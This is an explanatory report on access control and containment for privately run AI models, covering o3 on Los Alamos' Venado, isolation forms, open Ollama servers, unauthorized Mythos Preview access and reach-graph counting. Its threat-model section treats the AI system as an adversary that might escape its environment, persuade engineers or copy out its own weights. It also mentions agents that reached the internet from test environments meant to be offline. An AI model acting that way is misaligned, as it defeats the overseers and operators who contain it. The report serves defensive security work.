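# Access control and containment for closed, single-deployment AI systems

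## The system, its parts and the people around it

Access control determines who may do what to a computer system. Containment limits what a running system can send, change or affect outside its own environment. Both apply to AI models that an organisation runs privately, for example on a classified network, on a company's own servers or in a sealed test environment. Running a model privately is not enough to protect it, because people still need access to install the model, use it and maintain the machines it runs on.

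A closed, single-deployment system is an AI model whose weights are not public and which runs as one instance in one bounded environment for a defined group of people. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model elsewhere, outside all the controls on the original. An instance is one installation with one set of settings and one login system, even if it runs on many processors.

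A public chatbot differs from a closed system in nearly every respect. The company that trained the model keeps the weights on machines it owns or rents, serves the model from many data centres, and lets anyone with an account send requests over the internet. Customers have no access to the weights, but the company may be able to read what they type. In *Securing Intelligence*, a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) treat that visibility as a main reason for sensitive organisations to run models on isolated networks instead, and cite the leak of Samsung's source code through ChatGPT. Their argument is sound with respect to the provider seeing queries. They also list prompt injection, in which planted text makes a model follow a stranger's instructions, among the risks of cloud models. Isolation helps less against prompt injection, because a model on an isolated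 network still processes documents written elsewhere.

Anyone can download a model whose weights are openly published, and the publisher cannot recall the copies. An organisation that runs such a model on a sealed network has no secret weights to guard, but it still has to protect its users' data, its logs and the rest of the system.

### One real deployment: o3 on Venado

Venado is a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, one of three laboratories that do research for the US nuclear weapons programme under the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) that it would work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, where researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia would share it. Reasoning models work through intermediate steps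 before they answer.

Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* gives the fullest account of the installation. The reporter Joshua Keating published it in April 2026 after visiting in January. In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived with armed security, carrying the o3 model's weights in locked metal briefcases. The laboratory's computers are not connected to the wider internet. Researchers query the model from their desktop computers, much as the public uses ChatGPT.

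Researchers first used Venado for general science. The laboratory then moved it to a classified network so that weapons researchers could use it, and some running projects lost access. Keating dates the move to August 2025, while Los Alamos National Laboratory's announcement of 28 August (2025) says only "earlier this year". The move changed who could use the system, although the machine stayed the same.

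Nobody seems to have published a count of how many people this includes. OpenAI gave a figure of about 15,000 scientists, but that is for the National Laboratories as a whole. The case does show that one instance can serve the staff of three institutions. Restricted systems can be far larger. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) describes a US military platform with 3 million civilian and military users.

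The word "single" describes only the installation. OpenAI also offered o3 to the public through its own services, so an adversary could study how o3 behaves without access to Los Alamos. It is not publicly known whether the copy on Venado had the same safeguards as the public one.

Keating's article still names o3, and no later public account seems to describe a newer model on Venado or a different group of users. This is weak evidence that nothing changed in 2026, since a laboratory can update a classified machine without telling anyone. The public record is also slightly unclear about the original model. Los Alamos named o3, while NNSA (2025), in its version of the same announcement, mentioned only "o-series" models. Two more machines, Mission and Vision, are coming, one for weapons research and one for less classified work. Keating expected their debut in summer 2026. NNSA (2026) wrote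 in July that a first server would arrive that summer for testing, with full deployment in 2027 and 2028.

Venado's surroundings may change sooner than Venado itself. The head of NNSA wrote in War on the Rocks' *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* that the weapons laboratories are building an interconnected web of AI supercomputers. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* reports that the agency has also authorised its first cloud environment for secret and restricted data. If Venado joined such a web, someone would have to redraw its boundary and count its users again.

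### What needs protecting

Eight parts of a system like this need protection: the weights, the system prompt, the tools and their credentials, the serving software, the login system, the logs, the users' data and the answers.

The weights come first because their loss is permanent. A thief with a copy can run the model without logs or limits, retrain it to drop its refusals, and search it for weaknesses at leisure. Changing passwords afterwards does not stop any of this. A copy can also fit on a pocket-sized drive, since a model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte. The size of o3 is not public, but judging by the briefcases, one person could probably carry it.

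Weights can also contain other people's secrets. Keating describes the records of more than 1,000 US nuclear tests as training data for AI at the laboratory, but doesn't say whether anyone has trained o3 itself on them. If someone has, a person with a copy of those weights might be able to recover parts of the records, because models can reproduce pieces of their training data.

The system prompt contains the standing instructions that the model receives before any user's message. An adversary who reads it learns the model's rules and perhaps which tools it has. An adversary who can rewrite it gains much more, because a single edit changes the answers to every user. Protecting the system prompt from tampering therefore matters more than keeping it secret.

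Tools are programs that the model can call, for instance to search an archive or run a calculation. Credentials are the passwords or keys that give a tool access to the system it works on. Someone who steals the credentials for an archive can get into it directly, without going through the model.

The serving software loads the weights into memory, passes requests to the model and returns its answers. Anyone who controls it can read and alter all the traffic and is well placed to reach the weights. The login system matters because almost every other control relies on it. An adversary who can create accounts or take over existing ones looks like an authorized user to the rest of the system.

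Logs record requests, answers, tool calls and the actions of staff. Anyone who reads them can learn what an organisation is working on, and an intruder can delete them to hide what they did. Users' data (the files they upload and the conversations they keep) is often the most sensitive material in the environment and the reason for isolating it. The answers are also worth stealing, but it may be worse if an adversary makes them wrong without being noticed. Los Alamos uses Venado to study how plutonium ages, and a false result there could mislead people for years.

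### Using, seeing, changing and copying

"Access" covers at least four things. Using a system means sending it requests and reading the answers. Seeing means reading something that an ordinary answer would not contain, such as the system prompt or another person's conversation. Changing means altering any part of the system, from a setting to the weights. Copying means taking a part away in a form that still works or can still be read elsewhere.

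A person can have some of the four kinds of access without the rest. An auditor may be allowed to read the logs but have no account for asking the model questions. A researcher can use the model without ever seeing its weights. An administrator of the storage may be able to copy the weights without ever having used the model. A thief who copies the weights can use and change the copy freely, but does not get the logs or users' files unless he takes those too.

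Access to the model can also give users access to files they have no right to read. If the model searches an archive with its own credentials, the archive checks the model's rights when it should check the user's, and the model can use restricted files to answer that user's question. This matters on Venado, where, Vox reports, the chatbot has access to some of the country's most sensitive data on nuclear weapons and its users come from three laboratories. Public accounts do not explain how the laboratories keep material that one researcher is allowed to see from another who is not. Los Alamos keeps at least some of the data on physical media that are not connected to any accessible network.

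The question "who can reach the system?" is incomplete unless it specifies a part of the system and a kind of access. Eight parts and four kinds of access make 32 possible lists of names. Several will be empty or make no sense, but "researchers from three laboratories" fills in only one of them, the list of people who may use the model to get answers.

### Who does what

Four roles cover most of the people around such a system. A user is allowed to send requests to the model and read its answers. An operator runs the service, which includes setting the system prompt and limits, choosing the tools and opening accounts. An administrator controls the machines, network, storage or login system beneath the service. The supplier role covers the company that trained the model and handed it over, as well as any contractor or cloud provider that hosts it. One person can hold several roles, and in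 a small company one engineer may be user, operator and administrator.

AI companies often use "operator" in another sense. In Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models, for example, an operator is typically a business that builds a product on the model through Anthropic's interface. The business may write the system prompt, but it doesn't control the servers. In a closed deployment, the operator may work in the same building as the machine, perhaps beside the administrator, so a safety argument that relies on "operators" having limited powers needs to be checked before it is applied there.

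The users are the easiest group to identify on Venado. The operator is presumably Los Alamos, which the contractor Triad National Security manages for the government. However, no public source identifies the people who set the system prompt or approve accounts. The administrators would include staff of the laboratory's high-performance computing division.

OpenAI is the supplier, and Microsoft had a part in the deployment. OpenAI's role continued after delivery. The company promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety advice from its own researchers with security clearances. Someone can review use cases without an account on the machine, and whether any of these reviewers has one is not public.

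Other arrangements leave the supplier with more to do than Venado's does. Sandia National Laboratories' *SandiaAI chat* describes a separate instance of ChatGPT in Sandia's own section of Microsoft's cloud. The project manager says that neither Microsoft nor OpenAI receives the questions or the answers, though Microsoft still owns the hardware. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* (2026) reports that under OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, the company deploys only through the cloud, keeps control of its own safety software and involves staff with security clearances. The Pentagon's deployment and Venado's are both "classified", but the supplier's role in them is quite different.

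### Checking identity and granting rights

A system that gives different people different powers has to authenticate and authorise every request. Authentication establishes who is asking, with a password, a smart card or something similar. Authorisation decides whether that person may do what they ask. A researcher who logs in to Venado under her own name has been authenticated, but that alone should not entitle her to read a colleague's conversations.

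Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the classic rules for access control in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). The best known of their eight design principles is least privilege, which gives each person or program only the access its task needs. They also held that a system should refuse access unless a rule grants it (fail-safe defaults), check every access to every object (complete mediation), and, where feasible, require two keys instead of one (separation of privilege). The protection mechanisms should be simple enough to inspect, should not depend on a secret design, and should be easy enough that people use them correctly out of habit. Users should share as little machinery as possible, because information can pass between users through anything they share.

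Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about ordinary programs, and two of the principles fit AI models badly. A model is too complex to inspect, and a single instance serving three laboratories is shared machinery. The sensible response is to keep authorisation out of the model. An operator could write in the system prompt that the model must not discuss a certain project with users who lack clearance for it, but a cleverly worded question may get round that instruction. A separate program can instead withhold the project's files from the model whenever an uncleared user is asking, and this protection does not depend on how the model responds.

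### Three adversaries

Controls should be based on a threat model, which states what needs protection, from whom, and what those adversaries can do. For a closed deployment, the adversaries should include outsiders, insiders (people who can do harm with access they were given for their work) and the AI system itself.

The AI system is included, although it is also what is being guarded, because it may have capabilities that help it get around access controls. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists capabilities that developers should test for, and several bear directly on access. These include knowledge of the system's own surroundings, including who has administrative access; the ability to break out of its local environment by exploiting a software flaw or persuading an engineer; and the ability to devise ways of copying out its own weights.

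Shevlane and colleagues propose separate tests for whether a model has a capability and whether it is disposed to use it. Their rule of thumb, though, is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or has goals that differ from its developers'. Security staff already reason this way about people. A bank limits what a clerk can transfer without waiting for evidence of dishonesty. This approach can restrict a well-behaved model for what it might do and make it less useful, but many of the limits that would hold back a hostile model, such as narrow permissions for its tools, also hold back a user who tries to cause harm through it.

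| Adversary | Starting position | Likely aims | Assumed abilities | First controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | No account and no authorised entry | The weights, users' data, false answers | Money, time and skill; for a weapons laboratory, those of a foreign state | Isolation, authentication, guarded storage and transport |
| Insiders | Valid access as user, operator, administrator or supplier's staff | Anything beyond what their work needs | Knowledge of the system and the trust of colleagues | Least privilege, joint approval, logs that they cannot edit |
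| The AI system | Inside the environment, with its tools and its users' attention | Actions that its operator did not authorise, including copying itself out | Skill with software, knowledge of its surroundings, persuasion of users | Narrow tool permissions, limits on outgoing data, logs beyond its reach |

The rows overlap. An outsider who takes over a researcher's account starts with an insider's access, and controls designed only to detect unknown users will miss him. A model that persuades an administrator to do something is using the administrator's powers, so limits on the administrator also protect against the model.

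The rows of the table also need revision at different times. The second row changes when new staff or a new contractor arrives. The third changes with a new model, even if the network stays the same, because assumptions about o3's skills may not hold for its successor. Given the lack of public information about model updates on Venado, outsiders cannot tell whether an assessment made for o3 still describes the machine.

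## Isolation in name and isolation in practice

To be complete, a claim that an AI system is isolated must specify whom it is isolated from, which part of the system is isolated, and over which channel. A channel here is any path along which requests, data or instructions can travel, such as a network cable, a portable drive or a researcher's memory.

The laboratory keeps Venado off the wider internet, so people on the public internet cannot send requests to its copy of o3. But researchers at three laboratories can do so from their own desks, and the model's weights came in from outside in a briefcase. Someone told only that the machine is "isolated" could easily assume that both were impossible.

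Nominal isolation is the separation described in a design, contract or policy. Practical reach is the set of people and programs that could use, read, change or copy a given part of the system, directly or through others. Suppose a contract limits use of a model to twenty engineers, who share one password. If five of them are replaced and nobody changes the password, at least twenty-five people can use the model despite the limit of twenty.

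### Four forms of isolation

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and less trusted networks. A restricted enclave is a section of a network with its own boundary, where a firewall or similar device lets through only the traffic its rules allow. A dedicated cloud tenant is part of a cloud provider's service reserved for one customer, like the section of Microsoft's cloud where Sandia runs its instance of ChatGPT. A software sandbox is a set of limits that one program, often the operating system, places on another, so that the second can access only certain files and connections.

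| Form | What it cuts off | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Air gap | Live connections from less trusted networks | Drives and equipment that people carry in or out, and everyone on the same side of the gap |
| Restricted enclave | Traffic that the boundary's rules forbid | Permitted traffic, the administrators of the boundary device, other machines inside the enclave |
| Dedicated cloud tenant | Other customers of the same provider | The provider's staff and hardware, the login page, anything the customer opens by mistake |
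| Software sandbox | The program's access to the rest of the machine | Anyone who controls the machine, tools the operator has granted, connections left on by mistake |

An air gap isolates a system from a particular network. A classified network, for example, can connect many sites without being connected to the internet. A model on that network is air-gapped from the internet, but every other computer on the network may be able to reach its login page.

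The strictest enclaves put a guard at the boundary, which passes a message only if it meets set conditions, such as having a listed sender and recipient and a security label that permits release. Engineers have built guards for classified networks since the late 1970s. One early guard sent outgoing email through a human reviewer. A guard greatly restricts a connection but doesn't remove it, so a network with a guard has no air gap on that side, even if its documents say it does.

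In a cloud tenant, the provider and customer share the work of isolation, and either can undo it. Even if the provider fully separates its customers from one another, a customer can still expose its own systems to the internet. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) describes scans by the security company Lava between March and May 2026. Lava found more than 2,000 servers whose monitoring data anyone on the internet could read. The servers belonged to nearly 300 organisations and reported on over 12,000 graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models. The data showed what hardware a server had and how busy it was, but did not include models or prompts, so this was a small leak of the "seeing" kind. Voltage Park, the cloud provider associated with the largest group, said that its customers had set up most of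 the exposed monitoring services.

A sandbox limits what a program can do to its surroundings, but it does little to stop a person who logs in to the machine from copying the weights. It can also fail to contain the program, as when AI agents reached the internet from test environments that were supposed to be offline.

Ranking the four by strength, from air gap down to sandbox, gives an order that is about right against a remote outsider but may not hold against an administrator. If one engineer holds every password in an air-gapped room and also keeps the logs, the gap does nothing to restrain him, while a cloud tenant that records administrators' actions where they cannot edit them restrains them at least somewhat. The organisation has vetted the engineer, whereas an internet connection exposes the system to everyone else, so the air gap is a good place to start. It is not enough on its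 own, because people still have to carry things across it.

### Paths that stay open on purpose

New model versions, fixes for the serving software and new documents come from outside. On an air-gapped system, someone copies them to a drive or disc, checks them and carries them over, along with anything harmful the checks missed. Suppose each delivery has a 1% chance of bringing in something harmful unnoticed. With monthly deliveries, the chance of this happening at least once in a year is 1 − 0.99<sup>12</sup>, or about 11%. With weekly deliveries, it is 1 − 0.99<sup>52</sup>, or about 41%. The 1% is invented, and real deliveries from one supplier are not independent of each other, but more frequent deliveries clearly increase the risk. Less frequent deliveries, however, leave known software flaws open for longer to anyone already inside.

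Technicians enter the site for maintenance and remove broken parts. A failed disk returned to its manufacturer may still hold the weights. Backups are often kept in another building under different administrators, who may be able to copy any weights, logs or user files they contain. If the backups are on the company's ordinary storage, the data in them is only as isolated as that storage.

Remote support lets a vendor's engineer connect from elsewhere to fix a fault. This is normal on company servers, but a server is not air-gapped while the connection is on. Trouble often comes later, when the connection is left on after the fault is fixed.

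Shared login systems are harder to spot. Many organisations use one login system for everything so that staff don't need several passwords and the organisation can close all of a leaver's accounts at once. If the model uses that system too, anyone who can create accounts or reset passwords for the whole organisation can give themselves access to the model, even if they were never told it exists.

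Finally, users carry answers out. That is the purpose of the system, and no boundary device can inspect what a researcher remembers.

A person can carry a few paragraphs out of an isolated system by memory, while a small drive can hold the whole model. Strict control of drives therefore protects the weights well but does almost nothing to keep the model's answers from getting out, so anyone who claims a system is isolated has to say which part of it the claim covers.

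### The group that used Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), 12 launch partners, including Anthropic, and around 40 other organisations could use it for defensive security work. Because it served several dozen organisations, Mythos Preview was not strictly a closed, single-deployment system, but its claimed boundary was similar, with secret weights and access limited to selected organisations.

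Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people from a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced, 7 April. They reportedly got in through the environment of a company that works for Anthropic, with some help from a contractor's employee. Their access lasted at least two weeks, since *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays that they still had it when Bloomberg's story appeared.

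Anthropic confirmed much less than this. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model* quotes the company's 22 April statement that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". Anthropic added that it had found no evidence of activity beyond its vendors or of any effect on its own systems. This is only weak evidence that there was none, because the story had been public for just one day.

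The rest of the account depends on Bloomberg's reporting, which cites documents and one person who asked not to be named. Some of it is well supported. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, and the demonstration seems hard to fake. But it does not establish when the access began or how many other people had it. The group itself is the source for the claim that it acted from curiosity and avoided cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* adds a second-hand, hedged claim that the breach may have exposed other Anthropic models.

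A day after Bloomberg's story, Jungco (2026) reported in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* that the investigation was open and the vendor unidentified. No later public account seems to name the vendor or give an end date for the access. It is also unclear whether Anthropic had noticed anything before journalists asked.

Nobody has reported that the group copied the weights. If it did not, the isolation kept the group from copying the model but not from using it, and Anthropic could end the group's access by closing the path.

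David Lindner, chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the selected companies probably had access. His figure is a guess, but his reasoning is good, because a list of organisations gives little indication of how many people have access. However, the reported path ran through a contractor to Anthropic, whom a count of the partners' employees would probably have missed. Lindner also said that if a random forum could get in, China already had. A foreign state could recruit a contractor too, but he offered no evidence that one had.

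### Model servers open to anyone

Ollama is free software for running openly published models on one's own hardware. A standard installation accepts requests only from the machine it runs on and requires no password. The owner can make it reachable over the internet, and some common ways of installing it can do so without the owner noticing. Strangers can then use, add, copy and delete models on it. The weights are usually public already, but the owner could lose computing power, control over the answers, and perhaps data if the model has access to any.

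Researchers have counted these servers by scanning the internet. For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried every IPv4 address once a day for a year and recorded those that replied as an Ollama server would. SentinelLABS and the internet-mapping company Censys pooled 293 days of observations for *Silent Brothers*. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) covers a single day, but Censys also sent each server two harmless questions. The newest count comes from the security company Rapid7, which looked for traces of outsiders in the lists of models on open servers. Cornelißen (2026) reports it in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*.

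| Scan | Period | Open servers | Further findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | February 2025 to February 2026 | 152,137 addresses in total, 13,254 on an average day | 26% appeared on one day only, 10% on 90 days or more |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days | 175,108 hosts in total | 36% appeared once, while 13% produced nearly 76% of observations |
| Censys | One day in September 2025 | 21,100 hosts, or about 10,600 without likely decoys | About 1,500 answered at least one question |
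| Rapid7, in Cornelißen | 10 November 2026 | 7,675 | 4,209 (54.8%) showed signs of outsiders |

The totals above 150,000 are the most likely to be quoted, but they overstate how many servers are open at any one time. Xu and colleagues' total is more than eleven times their daily average. Providers also reassign addresses, so one machine can appear under several. The long-lived servers deserve more attention than the total. In the same data, 6,619 addresses were open on at least 180 days. They make up 4.4% of all addresses but account for at least about a quarter of the 4.8 million daily observations.

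The counts also contain errors in both directions, which won't necessarily cancel out. Security researchers run decoys, machines that imitate an open server to attract attackers. Censys roughly halved its figure by removing hosts that offered an implausible number of services, but under Xu and colleagues' definition, a convincing decoy counts as a server. Xu and colleagues also missed servers because they checked only the standard port (the numbered entry point the software normally uses). Censys found more than a quarter of its servers on other ports.

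Servers described as "open" also vary in what they allow. Only about 14% responded when Censys sent them a prompt. The others may have been too slow or had no working model, and some may have blocked prompts while still listing their contents. SentinelLABS found that 48% of hosts advertised support for tools, and it considers tools on an unprotected server the most severe risk in its data. Advertised support shows that the software and model can use tools, but it does not prove that the owner had connected one to anything valuable.

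Rapid7's result is the most worrying of the four because it concerns what outsiders did. More than half of the open servers listed models or markings that their owners had probably not added. The share of servers that outsiders used could be higher, since someone who only queries a model adds nothing to the list. Some of the markings may come from automated programs that tested a server only once.

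Xu and colleagues counted 16,059 servers on their last day, and another team counted 7,675 nine months later, but the teams used different methods, so the lower figure doesn't show that the problem shrank. Sabin (2026), in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*, reports that Censys found 63% more AI-related infrastructure exposed on the internet than nine months before. That category is much wider than model servers, and it would grow with the number of installations even if owners were no more careless. The security company Intruder examined about a million services and found many freshly installed AI services without any login, but it chose the million by names such as "ai" and "llm" in their addresses and calls its sample a slice.

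An internet scan cannot distinguish a server opened deliberately from one whose owner thinks it is private. Often the owner cannot be identified either, and SentinelLABS was unable to classify 16% to 19% of its hosts, depending on the method. Internet scans also miss servers that are open to every employee on a company's internal network, which may be the more common failure in closed deployments. Because nobody knows how many private Ollama servers exist, the share that is open by mistake cannot be calculated from these counts.

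There is some evidence that owners neglect these servers. Xu and colleagues identified servers running versions with known flaws and checked the same addresses months later. Between 0.43% and 2.90% had upgraded, depending on the flaw. Many had disappeared by then, so these figures are an imperfect measure of neglect, but an owner who never updates a server is also unlikely to check who can reach it.

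### Older evidence from industrial networks and air gaps

Operators of power stations, pipelines and factories faced the same problem long before private language models existed. They commonly believed that the networks controlling their machinery were separate from the office networks where staff read email. In May 2011, Sean McGurk, who then directed the US Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity operations centre, told a congressional subcommittee that in hundreds of visits to private companies, government assessors had never found a control network fully separate from the business network. They found an average of 11 direct connections between the two networks, and up to 250 in extreme cases.

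These figures are old, and companies that agree to a government assessment may not be typical. Some of the direct connections would also have had firewalls, so a stranger could not necessarily have used them. But the conclusion does not depend much on the average. If hundreds of assessments found no fully separate network, an owner's belief that a network is separate is poor evidence that it is.

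Real air gaps have failed as well. *Jumping the air gap* (2021), a review by the security company ESET, counted 17 known malicious toolkits for getting into air-gapped networks over 15 years. All of them relied on USB drives, one of the paths that stay open on purpose. The low number could mean that such attacks are rare or that few are found. It is also a count of toolkits, not victims, so it gives no failure rate for air gaps. Some attackers evidently thought the effort worthwhile, and the weights of an advanced model would be worth a good deal of effort.

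### Why the boundaries failed

Misconfiguration explains many of the open Ollama servers and the exposed monitoring data. Somebody chose or accepted a setting without knowing what access it allowed. This is the easiest cause to find, because a tester can try to reach the system from each network that should have no path to it. The test has to include the organisation's internal networks, which outside scanners do not cover.

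Leftover connections probably account for much of what McGurk's assessors found. They can arise without anyone making a mistake, when a link set up for a repair or a monthly report stays in place after the need has passed. A list of connections helps only if each one has a named owner and an end date, because otherwise everyone assumes that someone else still needs the connection.

Third parties were reportedly the way in to Mythos Preview, and they were also involved in a series of incidents in autumn 2026. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for building and hosting AI applications that disclosed security incidents between October and early November. In several cases the attackers were after keys that customers had stored on the platform to use AI models elsewhere.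 A customer could have lost its keys this way even if it had configured everything correctly. Wiz found no flaw common to all the incidents and not enough evidence to attribute them all to one group.

Those incidents involve shared credentials too, because a stored key works for whoever holds it. Wiz followed two stolen keys, and someone tested each within 30 minutes of the theft. One key then received between 14 and 120 requests a day until the fourth day, when about 800,000 arrived in 30 hours and roughly 90% succeeded. For the first few days, the only sign the owner had was a small number of unexplained requests. Someone could plausibly notice that many on a closed system with a small group of known users, but only if each user has separate credentials, because the log for a single shared key shows only that the key was in use.

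An incident can have more than one of the four causes. Fireworks AI, one of the 14 platforms, said that an outsider had used internal credentials to read customers' stored settings. This was a third-party failure for the customers and a credential failure for the company.

All these cases are biased in the same way, because the record includes only failures that someone discovered. Discovery can take a long time even when an organisation is looking for a failure in its own files. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 records of tests in which its models might have had internet access by mistake. The search found three incidents but missed a set of relevant records. In August 2026, staff gathering records for an outside reviewer found a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

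The bias is probably worse for closed systems. Outsiders found the open Ollama servers and warned at least one of the hosting platforms, and the people who got into Mythos Preview showed it to a journalist. Outsiders can't scan a sealed classified network, few journalists can reach it, and its owner has reasons to keep quiet about a failure. The shortage of public cases from such networks is therefore only weak evidence that their boundaries hold.

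## Counting who can reach the system

Before a failure occurs, the owner of a sealed system can work out who could get in. This depends mostly on the powers people already have over accounts, machines and disks, and the owner can map those powers and count the people who hold them.

Organisations usually start from an access list, which records the accounts that may do a particular thing. The list undercounts the people who can reach the system because it leaves out those whose control of the accounts or machines gives them an operator's power over the weights. Someone who can reset an operator's password can log in as that operator. A programmer who can change the serving code has at least as much control over the model as an operator does. A technician who holds the disks can read them without logging in.

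### Drawing the graph and searching it

A directed graph is a set of points (nodes) with arrows (edges) between them. In a reach graph, an edge from A to B means A can control B. The method has five steps.

1. List the people, accounts, machines and parts of the system as nodes. Include contractors, the supplier's staff and anyone with keys to the room.
2. Draw an edge from A to B wherever A can act as B, reset it, reprogram it or physically take it. A person has an edge to her own account, and a machine has an edge to any account whose credentials it stores.
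3. Choose one part of the system and one kind of access, such as copying the weights. Mark every node that can do this directly.
4. Search backwards. Mark every node that has an edge to a marked node, and repeat until a round adds nothing new.
5. Count the marked people. Marked accounts and machines are only routes, so they don't count.

The search handles each node and edge once, so an ordinary computer can process millions of them. Finding the edges takes much longer, because no single person knows them all. The help desk's powers are recorded in the login system's settings, the technicians' may be in a maintenance contract, and a spare key may be in somebody's drawer.

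### A worked example

Suppose a company runs a closed model that 89 people use or support, each in only one role. There are 60 users and 4 operators. Three platform administrators control the servers and the login system, and 2 backup administrators can read the backups but not restore them. Twelve help-desk staff can reset any account in the model's login system, which covers users and operators. The administrators log in through a separate system that the help desk does not run. Eight technicians take old disks away. Neither the disks nor the backups are encrypted. The numbers are invented.

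The access list allows only the four operators to copy the weights and 64 people (the users and operators) to send a prompt. The search gives different totals.

| Group | People | Route to the weights | Can copy the weights | Can copy them after the change | Can send a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 60 | None | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Operators | 4 | Their own accounts | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Platform administrators | 3 | The servers | 3 | 3 | 3 |
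| Backup administrators | 2 | The backups | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Help desk | 12 | An operator's account | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Technicians | 8 | The disks | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 89 | | 29 | 17 | 79 |

At least 29 people can copy the weights, more than seven times the number on the list. The help desk is the largest group, and a security review could easily overlook it because its staff don't work on the model.

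The "change" in the table removes the help desk's control over operators' accounts. This reduces the number of people who can reach the system from 29 to 17, and nobody loses access they need for their work with the model. Operators who forget their passwords then have to go to a platform administrator, which is a minor nuisance.

That result depends on the separate login system for administrators. If the help desk could reset the platform administrators' accounts too, its 12 members would still have a route to the weights, and the count would stay at 29. Removing an edge lowers the count only if it cuts someone's last route, so the owner should rerun the search after a change instead of subtracting from the old count.

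The search finds 79 people who can send a prompt: the 64 on the list, plus the platform administrators and the help desk. A technician or backup administrator could run a stolen copy elsewhere, but that would not be a use of this instance. The change to operators' accounts does not alter this count, because the help desk can still reset the accounts of 60 users.

The search assumes that one person can use each edge alone, so a step that needs two people must be modelled differently. The search does not estimate how likely any of the 29 is to do harm.

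### What theory says about predicting access

The access list comes from an older, more general idea called the access matrix. *Protection* (Lampson, 1971) describes this matrix as a table with a row for each domain (a context, such as a user's session, in which programs have certain powers) and a column for each object that needs protection. Each cell holds permissions such as "read" or "write". An access list is roughly one column.

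Lampson's matrix also has entries that let a domain change other entries. A domain with "owner" access to a file can give any domain any kind of access to that file. A permission can also carry a flag that lets its holder pass it on. Counting only the "copy" entries in the weights column therefore misses people who could add such entries.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether it is always possible to work out what such a matrix could become. In their model, a system has a fixed set of commands. Each command checks for certain rights and then performs simple operations that can add or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject (an active party, such as a program) or an object. A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it in a cell that did not already contain it. The safety question is whether a given right can ever leak from a given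 starting matrix.

They proved that this question is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system. The proof builds an access system that imitates a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer with an unlimited tape for memory. Each cell of the tape is represented by a subject that owns the subject for the next cell. The rights a subject has over itself record the symbol in its cell and, for the cell the machine is reading, the machine's current state. The system's commands change these rights as the machine would change its tape, and a particular right leaks if and only if the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can determine whether every Turing machine will reach its final state, so no algorithm can determine whether a right will leak in every access system.

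Counting is still useful. The backward search always finishes because it works on a fixed, finite graph. Harrison and colleagues stressed that their theorem does not stop anyone from deciding the question for a particular system. The difficulty arises when people can later create new accounts and programs under rules that depend on other rights.

Prediction remains hard even though a real organisation can have only so many accounts. That limit makes the question decidable in principle, but Harrison and colleagues showed that it is complete in polynomial space even without commands that create subjects or objects. Problems of this kind need only a moderate amount of memory, but every known method can take impractically long on large cases. They found an easier case, in which each command performs a single operation, but admitted that it was not very realistic. In *The Foundational work of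 Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later corrected a faulty assumption in the proof of how hard that case is, but the general theorem does not depend on that assumption.

It may be impossible to certify that access will stay safe under every future change, so for a closed deployment it is sensible to keep the rules for changing access few and simple, and to recount who can reach the system whenever those rules change.

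The 1976 paper also recommends removing trusted subjects from the matrix before testing for leaks. An operator can open an account for anyone, so a test that includes what operators might choose to grant will uninformatively show that anyone could get access. The worked example avoided this problem by following only the edges through which a person can take power without being given it.

### The take-grant model

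One year later, Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, showed that a narrower set of rules makes the question easy to answer. In their take-grant model, the edges of a graph carry rights. Someone with the "take" right over an account can acquire any right that account has, and someone with the "grant" right can give the account any right of her own. Subjects can also create new nodes and remove rights. Although the number of new nodes has no limit, the time to test whether a right can spread grows only in proportion to the size of the graph.

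*Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) describes the conditions the test checks. In the simplest case, where every node is an active party, Ann can get the right to copy the weights if somebody has it and an unbroken chain of take or grant edges connects her to that person. The edges can point in either direction if everyone on the chain cooperates.

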